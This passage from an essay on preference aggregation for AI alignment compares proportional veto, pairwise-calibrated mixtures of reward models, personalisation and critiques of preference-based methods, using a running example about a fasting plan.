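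Another approach gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. A group of 35 per cent of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer the same 65 per cent of policies, or slightly more, to it. The 35 people who rank *B* first prefer 75 per cent of all lotteries to the maximal lottery, so they can block it. If they cared only about avoiding *A*, they could keep *A*'s share below about 41 per cent. This gives some protection to a minority that considers a behaviour dangerous, although the model would still do it often.

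In simulations, an inspector could visit at most one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. Adding up rewards gave a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means that everyone does equally well, while quantile fairness and a version of the Borda rule for policies both gave 0.02. People's rewards were on different scales, which puts a simple sum at a disadvantage, and the comparison did not include relative utilitarianism, which removes differences in scale.

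These rules violate IIA, because a policy's rank depends on which other policies are possible. They also require a computer to estimate volumes, which is feasible for a few behaviours but seems infeasible when the behaviours are all possible texts.

### Proportional mixtures and personalisation

Halpern, Procaccia and their colleagues want a model's behaviour to reflect each side of a disagreement in proportion to its support. They train several reward models, give each a weight, and call the collection pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the fraction of people who do. Developers can then train a separate language model on each reward model. For each request, they can show the user several models' answers, let the user choose a model, or draw a model at random according to the weights.

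In the fasting example, three reward models with weights of 40, 35 and 25 per cent are perfectly calibrated. Drawing among the resulting language models gives *A*, *B* and *C* with those probabilities, so in this case the method amounts to random dictatorship and likewise fails to take compromises into account.

In other cases the percentages don't determine the lottery. If half the people rank *ABC* and half *CBA*, every pair splits evenly, and the same is true if half rank *BAC* and half *CAB*. Reward models that match the first population never choose *B*, whereas those that match the second choose it half the time. Both sets of models are calibrated for both populations, so pairwise data can't show which set is right.

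Perfect calibration is computationally hard to achieve, but approximate calibration needs only a few reward models. Halpern and colleagues trained theirs one at a time, each to correct the errors that remained. Two to four models together matched the observed percentages better than any single reward model could if it had to pick a winner in each pair. That is a fairly weak baseline, because an ordinary reward model can also predict a percentage.

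A mixture might include an extreme view, so they also prove that one can remove outliers without losing too much calibration. They identify outliers by how often a reward model disagrees with people's choices. In the fasting example, the reward model that puts *A* first disagrees 40 per cent of the time, the one that puts *B* first 43 per cent, and the one that puts *C* first 50 per cent. If *A* is the dangerous behaviour, this test would identify the wrong reward model as the outlier. They advise against calibration for some highly contested or sensitive questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

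Personalisation gives each user a model that fits their preferences. If the stakeholders are the users, all 100 can have their first choice, whereas under random dictatorship a user gets their first choice only 34.5 per cent of the time. Developers usually can't train a separate model for everyone, so they estimate a few numbers that describe each user and use them to adapt a shared model.

However, some people may rank *A* last because they fear what the plan will do to others, and personalisation does not address that concern. It would also give the full plan to anyone who wanted it, including people with eating disorders. Halpern and colleagues add in their survey that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, which is why some researchers propose limits. Users can differ within those limits, but people still have to agree on where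 to set them.

### Are preferences the right input?

All of these methods start from preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question this starting point. They note that AI researchers often justify aggregation with Harsanyi's theorem, substituting the AI system's preferences for the collective's. They raise practical, political and foundational objections to aggregation, and doubt that preferences adequately represent what people value. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

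Pairwise utilitarianism avoids part of this criticism because it requires neither expected utility nor transitive preferences over lotteries. But it still assumes that people can compare any two options. Someone who finds a user's freedom and health too different to weigh against each other may be unable to rank *A* and *C*. Recording this as indifference would treat the person as content with either.

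Rankings also leave out people's reasons. The 25 people who rank *C* first might think that models give poor medical advice, in which case evidence could change their minds, or they might object to fasting on principle. CoVal's written criteria preserve some of this information, but they also have to be aggregated. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average favoured assessing its effects on gender equality and leaving out moral commentary unless the user asks for it. Of these two criteria, only the first was kept in the condensed set, which is limited to four compatible criteria.

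In a negotiation, people with more time, skill or power may get their way, and a group that fails to agree still needs a way to decide. But discussion can produce options that were not on the ballot. Suppose the fasting panel comes up with *D*, under which the model first asks about the user's health, then gives the plan to those who can safely follow it and refers the others to a doctor. If everyone ranks *D* second, it beats *A* by 60 to 40, *B* by 65 to 35 and *C* by 75 to 25. Pairwise utilitarianism and the Borda rule would then both choose *D* for certain, while random dictatorship would never choose it.
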